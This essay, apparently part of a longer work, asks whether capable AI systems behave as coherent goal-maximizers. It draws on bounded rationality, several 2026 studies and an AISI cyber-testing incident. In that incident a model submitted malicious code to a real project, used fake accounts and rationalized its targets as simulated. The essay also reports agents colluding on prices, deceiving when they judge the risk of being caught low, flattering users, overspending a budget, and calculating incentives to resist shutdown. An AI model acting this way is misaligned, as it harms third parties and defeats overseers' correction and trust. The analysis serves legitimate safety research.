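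A combination lock is an extreme case. Suppose opening it adds 1 to an agent's utility and each try subtracts 0.02. A one-digit lock takes 5.5 tries on average, which subtract 0.11, so it is worth opening. A two-digit lock takes 50.5 tries, which subtract 1.01, so it is slightly not worth opening. If each try subtracts only 0.0002, a three-digit lock is worth opening but a four-digit lock is not. This hundredfold reduction lets the agent open locks only two digits longer, and a ten-digit lock is still far from worth trying.

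The number of variations in chess grows in a similar way. Simon's figure of 10^24 variations in sixteen moves implies about 32 choices per move. A machine that examined every variation would need a million times as much computing power to look four moves further ahead.

A good chess player doesn't examine every variation. If a ten-digit lock clicked whenever one digit was right, opening it would take at most 100 tries instead of up to ten billion. Much of what we call intelligence consists of noticing such clues. Simon said that whether his own shortcut worked depended on facts about the game, so it is hard to say in advance which problems will defeat a more capable agent. Limits on computation and knowledge never disappear, but an agent far from the theoretical optimum can still be far better than any human.

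Shortcuts also give opponents openings. In the RAND draft, Simon described a chess player who plans an attack on one side of the board and ignores the other, where the opponent then counterattacks. An AI that competes with other AIs may face harder problems as it improves, because its rivals are improving too.

### Choosing the best program

Satisficing describes how limited agents often behave, but it gives little general guidance on how to design them. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) proposed a standard called bounded optimality, under which a designer should look for the best program that a particular machine can run.

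A perfectly rational agent follows the rule

f_opt = argmax V(f, E),

where f can be any rule that turns observations into actions, E is a set of environments, and V is expected utility. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E),

where l has to be a program that machine M can run. Both formulas maximize expected utility, but the second searches only among behaviors the machine can actually produce, and it counts the time the machine spends thinking.

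Limits on computation time still matter a great deal. A chess program that always works out the right move might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time under tournament rules. The program could try to calculate how long to think about each move, but that also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by having the designer compare whole programs in advance.

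In one of their examples, an agent can use one of three procedures to make a decision. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent always has ten seconds, it should use the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those ten seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, for an average of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle one finishes half the time and averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The best program therefore uses the middle procedure, even though the slowest one makes better decisions when it finishes.

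Under bounded optimality, the designer judges a program by its expected utility, using the designer's own utility function. The program doesn't have to contain one. The best program might have inconsistent preferences in rare situations if removing them would slow it down in common ones. Someone who accepts bounded optimality can therefore agree with much of expected-utility theory without expecting every act of a capable AI to fit it.

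Limits can also change which behavior is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game theory problem, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose two players with unlimited computing power know how many rounds they will play. They will betray each other in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. But Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's proof that players with limited memory can have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. A model with unlimited players would leave out this possibility, and adding random mistakes to the model wouldn't fix that.

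Training an AI is a little like searching for a bounded-optimal program, since developers keep what scores well on the hardware they have. But training may not find the best program, and even the best program for the environments in E could do badly in others.

### Predicting a maximizer with unknown beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far watching an AI in a familiar environment lets an observer predict what it will do in a new one. They made the observer's task easier by assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility exactly, that the observer can see the utility it gets, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment. But the observer doesn't know the agent's world model, meaning its full picture of what causes what.

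Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit everything the observer has seen but make different predictions about these patients.

| | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
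|---|---|---|
| Familiar patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The models agree about the 40% of familiar patients who had the relevant blood pressure to begin with, but disagree about how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed theirs, a response nobody has observed.

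To be sure that the AI will reject treatment 0, the observer has to assume the worst case, in which treatment 0 would cure everyone in the unobserved 60% of the population and treatment 1 would cure none of them. The patients with the relevant blood pressure whom treatment 1 cured made up 40% of the population, and those whom treatment 0 cured made up 20%. Treatment 1's guaranteed advantage is then 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Since this is negative, the observer can't rule out either choice.

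The observer does better when the new environment resembles the old one. With made-up numbers, suppose 90% of familiar patients had the relevant blood pressure. Suppose also that 70% of all familiar patients had that blood pressure and were cured under treatment 1, compared with 30% under treatment 0. Even if the other 10% all favored treatment 0, treatment 1 would have an advantage of at least 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3, so a maximizer would certainly reject treatment 0.

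A real AI might maximize only approximately. Bellot and colleagues represent this with a threshold, λ, and assume that the agent reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than λ. In the made-up example, the observer can still rule out treatment 0 if λ is 0.2, but not if it is 0.4. So an observer has to know more to predict an agent that maximizes less exactly.

Other realistic assumptions make prediction even harder. If the medical AI's beliefs about familiar patients can be slightly wrong, the guaranteed advantage in the original example falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, past behavior doesn't rule out any decision. Watching the agent in several environments helps, as does knowing some of the causal relationships.

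These results concern what an observer can know for certain. An observer who can't rule out the second world model may still have good reasons to think it unlikely, and researchers can sometimes look inside an AI as well as watch it. But the results show why we can't predict what an agent will do just by assuming it is rational. Soviet planners reasoned logically about American missile silos and reached the wrong conclusion because they didn't know which facts the Americans were working from.

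### Bad behavior that looks right to the agent

A mistaken world model can also keep an AI behaving badly even when its rewards favor behaving well. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study an agent that can flatter users or be honest with them. The agent tries to win approval, but its flawed world model requires the approval rates for flattery and honesty to add up to 100%, so it can't represent a world where people like both.

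Suppose people actually approve of 90% of honest answers and 70% of flattering ones. An agent that always flatters sees 70% approval and concludes that honesty would get 30%. So it keeps flattering, and it never collects the evidence that would correct it. An agent that started out honest would see 90% approval and stay honest. If the agent mixes the two, what it learns depends on the mixture. Let π be the share of its answers that flatter. Its estimate of the approval rate for flattery settles at

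θ = 0.7π + 0.1(1 − π),

where 0.1 is the rate at which people disapprove of honest answers. This is above 0.5 when π is more than two thirds, so an agent that flatters more often than that will learn to flatter all the time.

An agent with an accurate model would be honest whenever people approved of honesty more often than flattery. For the flawed agent, honesty is the only stable result if people approve of honesty more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time. If they approve of both less than half the time, the agent keeps switching, because each choice turns out worse than it expected and makes the other look better.

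Xu and colleagues tested this on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model made 50 choices in a row and could see the results of its last ten. The models were reliably honest in roughly the region the theory predicts. They often got stuck on flattery when both choices paid well, and they switched most when both paid badly. But a much simpler rule, repeating a choice if it was just rewarded and switching if it wasn't, would produce a similar pattern, so the experiment doesn't show that the models held the flawed belief.

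A second experiment concerned deception. The payoff was 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception, and −100 for getting caught. Deception is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%, because at 45% its expected payoff is 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10, the same as for honesty. Xu and colleagues used system prompts (standing instructions to a model) to limit what each agent could believe about this risk. Agents confined to believing it was at most 10% kept deceiving almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught. Agents confined to believing it was at least 90% almost never did so, even when there was no risk.

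Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape an AI's beliefs as well as its rewards. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the models may simply have been following the prompts. It also doesn't show that training gives AI systems beliefs that evidence can't change. Under the proposal, the pessimistic agent is honest only because it is wrong about its chances of getting caught, and a more capable agent might discover the mistake.

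Still, the theory describes a real possibility. The world is more complicated than any agent's model of it, and an agent may never try the action that would reveal its mistake. Greater capability would probably remove crude errors like the one about flattery, but it might not remove errors about situations the agent has rarely or never encountered, such as deceiving its developers.

### Can a limited agent still resist shutdown?

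Limits on computation and knowledge make detailed predictions about a capable AI unreliable, but the AI can still be harmful. In the earlier shutdown example, allowing shutdown had an expected utility of 70 and preventing it had 95. An approximate maximizer that reliably notices only differences of more than 10 points would still prevent shutdown, because the difference is 25.

The same imprecision can also make an AI resist shutdown when a perfect maximizer wouldn't. In the version where being stopped was worth 90, allowing shutdown had an expected utility of 97 and preventing it had 95. The approximate maximizer can't reliably tell these options apart, so it might choose either.

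Satisficing doesn't remove the incentive to prevent shutdown. Under the main rule in Simon's 1955 paper, an agent accepts an option only if every possible outcome is satisfactory. In the original shutdown example, allowing shutdown could lead to an outcome worth 0, while preventing it guarantees 95. A satisficer with any aspiration level above 0 and up to 95 would therefore prevent shutdown, even if the chance of being stopped were only 3%. A maximizer would allow shutdown in that case.

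The RAND draft includes a milder rule, which requires an option's average result to be satisfactory. If the aspiration level is 60, both options pass, and the AI takes whichever it considers first, though Simon admitted he had no theory to predict the order. If the level is 80, only preventing shutdown passes. A developer who wants a satisficer to accept correction has to get its goals right, just as with a maximizer.

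Limits can even give an agent a reason to seek resources. If thinking took no time or resources, an agent would have no use for a faster computer. The agent in the search example improves its average result from 0.80 to 0.98 when the penalty for each look falls to a hundredth of its original size, so it would give up as much as 0.18 for that improvement, and more if it expected to search again.

An agent can also use too many resources without any plan to gain power. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies Simon's idea to current AI agents, which have to decide how much computation, money and human attention to use on each decision. In one of Foster's scenarios, an agent monitoring a cloud computing system detects a problem and responds by renting more machines and running more tools. Its owners see the cost only after the agent has gone over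 budget. A hard spending limit would prevent this, even if no one could predict what the agent would try to do.

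## Do present AI systems act as if they had one stable goal?

Researchers have tried to measure how consistent existing AI systems are, and their results seem to conflict. One group found that AI models often fail in inconsistent ways, especially when they reason for a long time. Another found that larger models have more consistent preferences.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because "one stable goal" can mean either that a utility function represents the system's choices or that the system is persistent, meaning it keeps working toward the same end over many steps and through changes in circumstances. Either can be true without the other. For example, a person can have consistent tastes in restaurants but never book a table, or be determined to eat at one particular place without ranking the others.

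### Bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how very capable AI is likely to fail. Such AI might consistently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, which is what alignment theorists have mostly worried about, or it might be a "hot mess" and do things that serve no goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, had suggested in 2023 that entities become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

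To tell these failures apart, the researchers borrowed a formula from statistics. If a model answers the same question many times, its average answer may be wrong, and its individual answers may also differ from that average. The formula is

error = bias² + variance,

where bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the individual answers scatter. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy has bias. One that gives a different reading every time you step on it has variance.

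Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means all of its error comes from inconsistency.

Because this is a share, it can rise while a model improves. Here is an example with made-up numbers.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
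|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Larger model | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 67% |

The larger model's answers scatter exactly as much as the smaller one's. Its error-incoherence is higher only because it no longer makes most of the smaller model's consistent mistakes. Calling the larger model "more incoherent" could therefore wrongly suggest that its answers had become more erratic.

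The measure also gives odd results on a single question. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer with probability q and otherwise answers correctly. With squared error, one of three scoring methods the researchers tried, the total error is 2q and bias² is 2q². Variance is the remaining 2q(1 − q), so error-incoherence, its share of the total, is 1 − q. A model that is right nine times out of ten therefore scores 90%, while a model that is right only once in ten scores 10%.

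Across many questions, error-incoherence depends on whether the model keeps missing the same ones. Suppose a model misses about 10 questions each time it takes a 100-question test. Its average grade is the same either way, but its error-incoherence is 0 if it always misses the same 10 and 90% if it has a 10% chance of missing each question each time.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The models answered difficult science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. They also fixed problems in real software, where automatic tests checked their code. In most of the experiments, each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also varied the worked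 examples in the prompt.

The researchers asked some of the safety questions without offering answer choices. These questions have no agreed correct answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the responses varied. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

The clearest finding was that models showed more error-incoherence on questions they thought about for longer on average. This happened with every frontier model and task the researchers measured. But models think longer about hard questions, so this result might show only that they are less consistent when a question is hard.

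To check this, the researchers split a model's attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were still considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate. In the software tasks, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

This shows that the difficulty of the question doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes it. A model might think for longer on some attempts because it is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So unusually long reasoning looks more like a symptom of confusion, and giving a model more time to think will probably help a little.

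The results on model size were mixed. The researchers used the Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and grouped the general knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Accuracy rose with model size in every group, and rose fastest on the hardest questions. Larger models were also more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy. It rose because larger models reduced bias faster than variance, as in the made-up example.

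The researchers also trained their own networks on an artificial task that resembles pursuing a goal. The task was like walking downhill to the lowest point of a long, narrow valley. A conventional optimization program found good paths, and the networks learned to copy its steps, writing out each one in digits. Each network then had to find its own way down, starting each step where its last one ended. Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom, but again their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it steadily.

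This experiment gives more direct evidence about persistence than a multiple-choice test, because the networks have to keep heading for one place. But they learned by copying single steps from a correct path, so they got no practice recovering from their own mistakes. Today's AI agents can get that practice when developers train them on whole tasks.

Averaging answers can also reduce inconsistency. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the made-up example, averaging four answers would cut the larger model's variance from 0.02 to 0.005 and its error-incoherence from 67% to 33%. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because many actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone and repeated. But it can compare several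 drafts before sending one, and the researchers expect other kinds of error correction to reduce inconsistency too.

*The Hot Mess of AI* also includes an opinion survey. One group of people ranked humans, animals, AI models and organizations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, which may reflect how much they know about each case. For example, we know far more about the contradictions in a famous scientist's life than about those in an ant's.

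### Do inconsistent answers mean inconsistent goals?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently and not in pursuit of any stable goal. They expect such failures to look like industrial accidents. Their measurements support the claim that failures will be inconsistent better than the claim that the AI won't be pursuing a stable goal.

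The results on science and general knowledge are evidence about reliability, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can be represented as maximizing expected utility or whether it persists toward a goal. An AI that gives five different answers to a physics question may have the goal of answering correctly every time, just as a chess player who wants to win every game may lose each one in a different way. Bias is no better evidence of a goal, since a model that always makes the same mistake in chemistry probably just has a false belief about chemistry. The software tasks are more relevant to persistence because they take many steps, but a model may also fail them because it lacks skill.

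The researchers chose tasks with clear correct answers because bias has no meaning without them. They believe the training objective in these tasks closely matched what people wanted. They point out that bias can arise when the model departs from its training objective or when the objective departs from what its developers intended. If developers specify an objective badly, the second kind of bias could come to dominate as models improve.

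Suppose a badly chosen objective contributes a constant 0.04 to bias², there is no other bias, and variance falls from 0.05 to 0.005. Total error halves, from 0.09 to 0.045, but error-incoherence drops from 56% to 11%. Most of the remaining error now comes from consistently pursuing the wrong objective. This is the criterion problem Hitch described, and better execution doesn't solve it. Hägele and colleagues say their results make research on badly specified goals more important, so they disagree with traditional alignment theory less than the phrase "hot mess" suggests.

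In other experiments, AI systems have consistently pursued a wrong goal. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe a well-known example from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to go right. When researchers later put the coin somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The agents and the game were simple, but alignment theorists had predicted this kind of failure.

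Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, meaning that each word or action changes its state and affects what comes next. Only a vanishingly small fraction of possible dynamical systems perfectly optimize one fixed objective. This is a good reason not to expect perfect optimization by chance, but developers don't pick systems at random, and approximate optimization is much less rare. People have built many programs that play good chess, even though a program picked at random would almost never do so.

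The models in the study are now several generations old. By the autumn of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, was studying later systems such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The figures for Sonnet 4 or o3-mini shouldn't be applied to them. Newer models might be more coherent, because the study found that larger models became more coherent on easy questions, and a question that was hard for Qwen3 may be easy for a newer model. But people give better models harder jobs, so users might see as much inconsistency as before.

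### Preferences that grow more consistent

*Utility Engineering* is the main evidence on the other side. It reports signs of utilities inside language models, but most of its experiments tested the models' choices. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and asked which outcome each model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B".

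Larger models made more decisive choices and were more consistent when the researchers presented the same comparison in different ways. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Because 500 outcomes can form more than 20 million sets of three, even a rate of 1% would leave about 200,000 circular sets.

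The researchers then looked for a utility function that would explain each model's choices. They allowed for some randomness by giving every outcome an average utility, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The fit improved steadily as models got larger.

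This formula helps explain how *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* can both be right. Suppose that x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model will choose x about 76% of the time and y, the worse option, about 24% of the time. *Utility Engineering* counted a fitted utility function as correct if it predicted the choice the model made more often, so by that test this model's preference for x is perfectly orderly. *The Hot Mess of AI* would have counted the same variation as inconsistency.

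Expected utility also requires consistent choices about risk, so the researchers included gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the utility a model seemed to give a gamble with the average utility it gave the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The two were closer in larger models, including when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the weighted average for the individual candidates. These results are direct evidence that expected utility can represent the models' preferences.

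Some of the evidence concerns whether models value things as means to an end. The researchers described 20 situations in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result, for example 70% versus 20%. Larger models tended to value starting points according to their likely results. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the models were relying on what they knew about the world.

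In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities guide more than the choice between "A" and "B". But the models only had to state a choice, and none of these tests shows that a model would persist in working toward an outcome over many steps.

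### How much do these tests depend on the questions?

Language models are sensitive to the wording of questions. Hägele and colleagues cite measurements of this by Errica and others, and note that AI test results vary a great deal. *Utility Engineering* tries to reduce one form of the problem, sensitivity to the order of the options, by presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders and combining the answers.

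Presenting each pair of options in both orders keeps a habit of choosing the first option from looking like a preference, but it can also hide the habit. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, so the fitted utilities would make it look indifferent between them. But anyone who controlled the order of the options could control what it chose. A true expected-utility maximizer wouldn't have this weakness unless it cared about the order. Larger models did better across the variations the researchers tried, but a long conversation or an assigned role might change the answers more than swapping two options does.

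The format also makes it hard to tell whether preferences are complete, because a model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap. If it picks each option about half the time, researchers could distinguish a gap from indifference by slightly improving one option. The finding that larger models are more decisive suggests that they have fewer gaps, but a model can be decisive simply because someone told it to decide.

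One result is even some evidence against a single stable set of preferences. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts delayed by up to five years. GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Hyperbolic curves also fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. People often show the same pattern, which can lead them to change their plans.

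Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.1n, where n is the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in ten months, which is worth 1,500 / 2 = $750 to it. If both rewards are 30 months further away, the $1,000 is worth 1,000 / 4 = $250 and the $1,500 is worth 1,500 / 5 = $300, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. But once the 30 months have passed, it will take the $1,000. The experiment didn't test whether models reverse their plans this way, because one option was always immediate. If they do, a model could have very orderly preferences on any given day and still not pursue one goal over time.

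Coherent preferences aren't necessarily dangerous. The larger models in *Utility Engineering* disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, although some capable models were exceptions. Their moderate liking for other kinds of power didn't change with model size. Larger models were less willing to have their values changed, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation would lead us to expect, but the paper says this isn't evidence that current models actively resist such changes.

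### Moral choices in forty models

Economists have another way to look for a utility function. When a shopper can afford either of two baskets with money left over and buys the first, they infer that the shopper prefers the first. If the shopper later buys the second when the first is again affordable with money left over, no single utility function of the usual kind explains both purchases. Researchers can therefore test for consistency by changing prices and watching what people buy.

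Seror adapted this method to moral questions. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the study gave about forty advanced models moral dilemmas in which the choices had prices, then checked whether each model's answers were consistent and whether they stayed stable when the questions changed slightly. At least one model from each major provider behaved as if it were maximizing a fairly stable moral utility function.

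Changing the questions repeatedly makes this a useful check on the worry about wording. But "at least one model from each major provider" is a modest result because it could hold even if most of the forty models failed. The result also concerns moral judgments that models gave in a survey. Like the choices in *Utility Engineering*, these answers help show whether a utility function can represent what models say they prefer, but a model may act differently when carrying out a task.

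*Utility Engineering* offers a hint of this problem. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the paper notes that the model may deny valuing people differently by country if asked directly. Both the choices and the denial are only words, while a more serious case in 2026 involved actions.

### When a model's judgment and conduct diverged

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing several models' cybersecurity skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case,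 it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the run, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of its behaviour this mistaken belief explained. They simulated the situation and added to the model's notes on its earlier work up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it what it thought.

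After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually described an attack as harmful and outside the scope of its task. But it attacked in every observed run where it continued the task, even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Saying that an action is harmful and then doing it anyway doesn't obviously conflict with expected-utility maximization, since an agent may care more about finishing its task. But Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by saying that the maintainer was simulated, and usually said that the maintainer was real when the researchers asked it directly in the same situation. An expected-utility maximizer would use the same estimate of the probability that the maintainer was real in both cases.

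Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches conclusions that allow it to continue. They listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid. For example, the model inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid justification they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been confused, it would probably have made some mistakes in the other direction.

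The replays are better evidence of persistence than anything in *Utility Engineering*. The model kept working toward its assigned task through repeated signs that it should stop. In the terms of *The Hot Mess of AI*, the failure was mostly bias rather than random error, because it happened every time. But the goal came from the test and ended with it. The researchers think the model was probably driven toward completing whatever task it had, although they say this is hard to analyze. This differs from having one goal of its own that it carries from task to task, as Omohundro's chess robot does.

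Other models had similar problems. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The institute also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in at most 8%. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, it was mostly because of practical obstacles, whereas Anthropic's newer models usually described an attack as harmful or outside the task.

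This could mean that newer models are better aligned, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is hard to interpret for a different reason, since it said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's models comes from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could still be an expected-utility maximizer, but tests would be a poor guide to its goals.

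Anthropic's own reading of the incident instead emphasizes the person the model was trying to deceive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the company as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also analyzed other incidents involving its models and found two recurring problems. One was biased reasoning about whether the model was on the real internet, much like the institute's finding. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harmful things in narrow pursuit of a task.

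The institute's replays also contain evidence of recklessness. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Written reasoning may not record everything that influenced a model, but if it is a fair guide, the models often failed to consider the harm while they were working, rather than weighing it and deciding to accept it. They knew enough to recognize the harm when someone asked. Simon would have recognized this as a problem of limited attention, which a theory of agents that always use everything they know would leave out.

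## Are AI systems better described as organizations than as single actors?

Many AI systems now consist of several models, or several copies of one model, that divide up a job and send each other messages. The rational-actor model was wrong about governments partly because a government has many parts. A theory that treats such an AI system as a single maximizer could be wrong for the same reason, however capable each part is.

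### Drexler's alternative to the single agent

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people who study very advanced AI usually imagine it as a mind with goals. They had borrowed the rational agent from theories that used it as an idealized model of human decision-makers, and applied it to AI. He thought this made one possible design look like the only one.

Drexler proposed that advanced AI could instead consist of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating documents or designing a machine part, an arrangement he called "comprehensive AI services". Together the services could do whatever a single general agent could do, and some of them would develop new services. Agents would be among the products, but progress wouldn't depend on them. A translation service, for example, might become far better than any human translator without pursuing any goal beyond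 translating the text it was given.

This argument is compatible with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Drexler pointed out that even trivial agents can satisfy them, and that an agent can apply a lot of intelligence to a narrow goal. He objected to inferring from high intelligence that an agent has a broad utility function covering the whole future.

In January 2026 Drexler published a revised version of a related essay, *The Resource Frame*, which compares AI development with biological evolution. Animals that fail to keep themselves alive leave no descendants, so evolution favored self-preservation. Developers, by contrast, keep whatever performs well on the tasks they care about, which don't include the system's own survival. Drexler grants that AI can still act as if it were trying to survive, for instance by imitating the people in its training data. But he treats this as a learned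 pattern that developers can change, and he worries more about AI that harms people while giving them what they seem to want.

The essay also weakens Omohundro's reason for expecting coherence. He imagined a machine that inspects its own design and removes the flaws. In Drexler's picture, AI tools help people improve other AI tools, rather than one lasting system improving itself. Developers might still remove inconsistencies, but only those that interfere with their work.

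For large projects, Drexler recommends a structure that human organizations already use. Some AI systems draw up alternative plans, people choose one, other systems carry it out with limited authority and resources, and still others check the results. *The Resource Frame* argues that its opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous agent, whereas Drexler only has to show that some safe designs exist. This is a fair reply to people who say safe designs are impossible, but it doesn't tell us which designs people will choose.

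### Will competition produce unified agents anyway?

Critics have replied that people will build unified agents because such agents are useful. An agent that tracks the whole situation and acts immediately can respond faster than a set of services that must pass each decision to a committee. This could matter in a cyberattack, a war or a financial market. Someone who wants more money might also prefer to tell one agent to earn it, without working out which services to hire.

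Drexler answers that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, unlike quick tactical ones. A company that spends a year building a factory loses little by letting its directors spend a week choosing the design. This seems right for slow decisions, but it is less reassuring when quick tactical choices add up to a strategy before anyone has reviewed it. Drexler has since accepted that people will probably build general agents, because language models made them easier to build than he had expected.

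Another reply is that separate services could combine into something that behaves like one agent. Drexler is right that a group of maximizers need not act like a maximizer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two AI services sell the same product and each can set a high or a low price. Each earns 6 if both choose high and 2 if both choose low. If only one chooses low, it earns 8 and the other earns nothing. Each service earns more with the low price whatever the other does, so both choose it, and together they earn 4. A single agent that controlled both prices and wanted the most total profit would set both high and earn 12.

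If the two services can reach an agreement and keep to it, they will also set high prices and earn 12, so from outside they will look like one agent.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents competed to sell a product that cost each of them the same amount. Each agent tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

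In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. They behaved alike without acting as one agent. So we can't predict whether separate services will combine just from how many there are or whether each has a limited job. It also depends on whether they can gain by cooperating and whether they find a way to do it.

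### Experiments with AI organizations

Even when agents are supposed to cooperate, the group may behave differently from its members. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They define an AI Organization as a group of agents that have different roles, communicate, and work toward a common goal. They gave each task both to a single agent and to an organization whose members all ran on the same model. Their main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

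In ten of the tasks, the AI worked as a business consultancy. These tasks drew on real cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a client wants a regional bank to grow and become more profitable, which a real lender had allegedly achieved by discriminating against borrowers. In the AI consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate the discussion before writing its own proposal.

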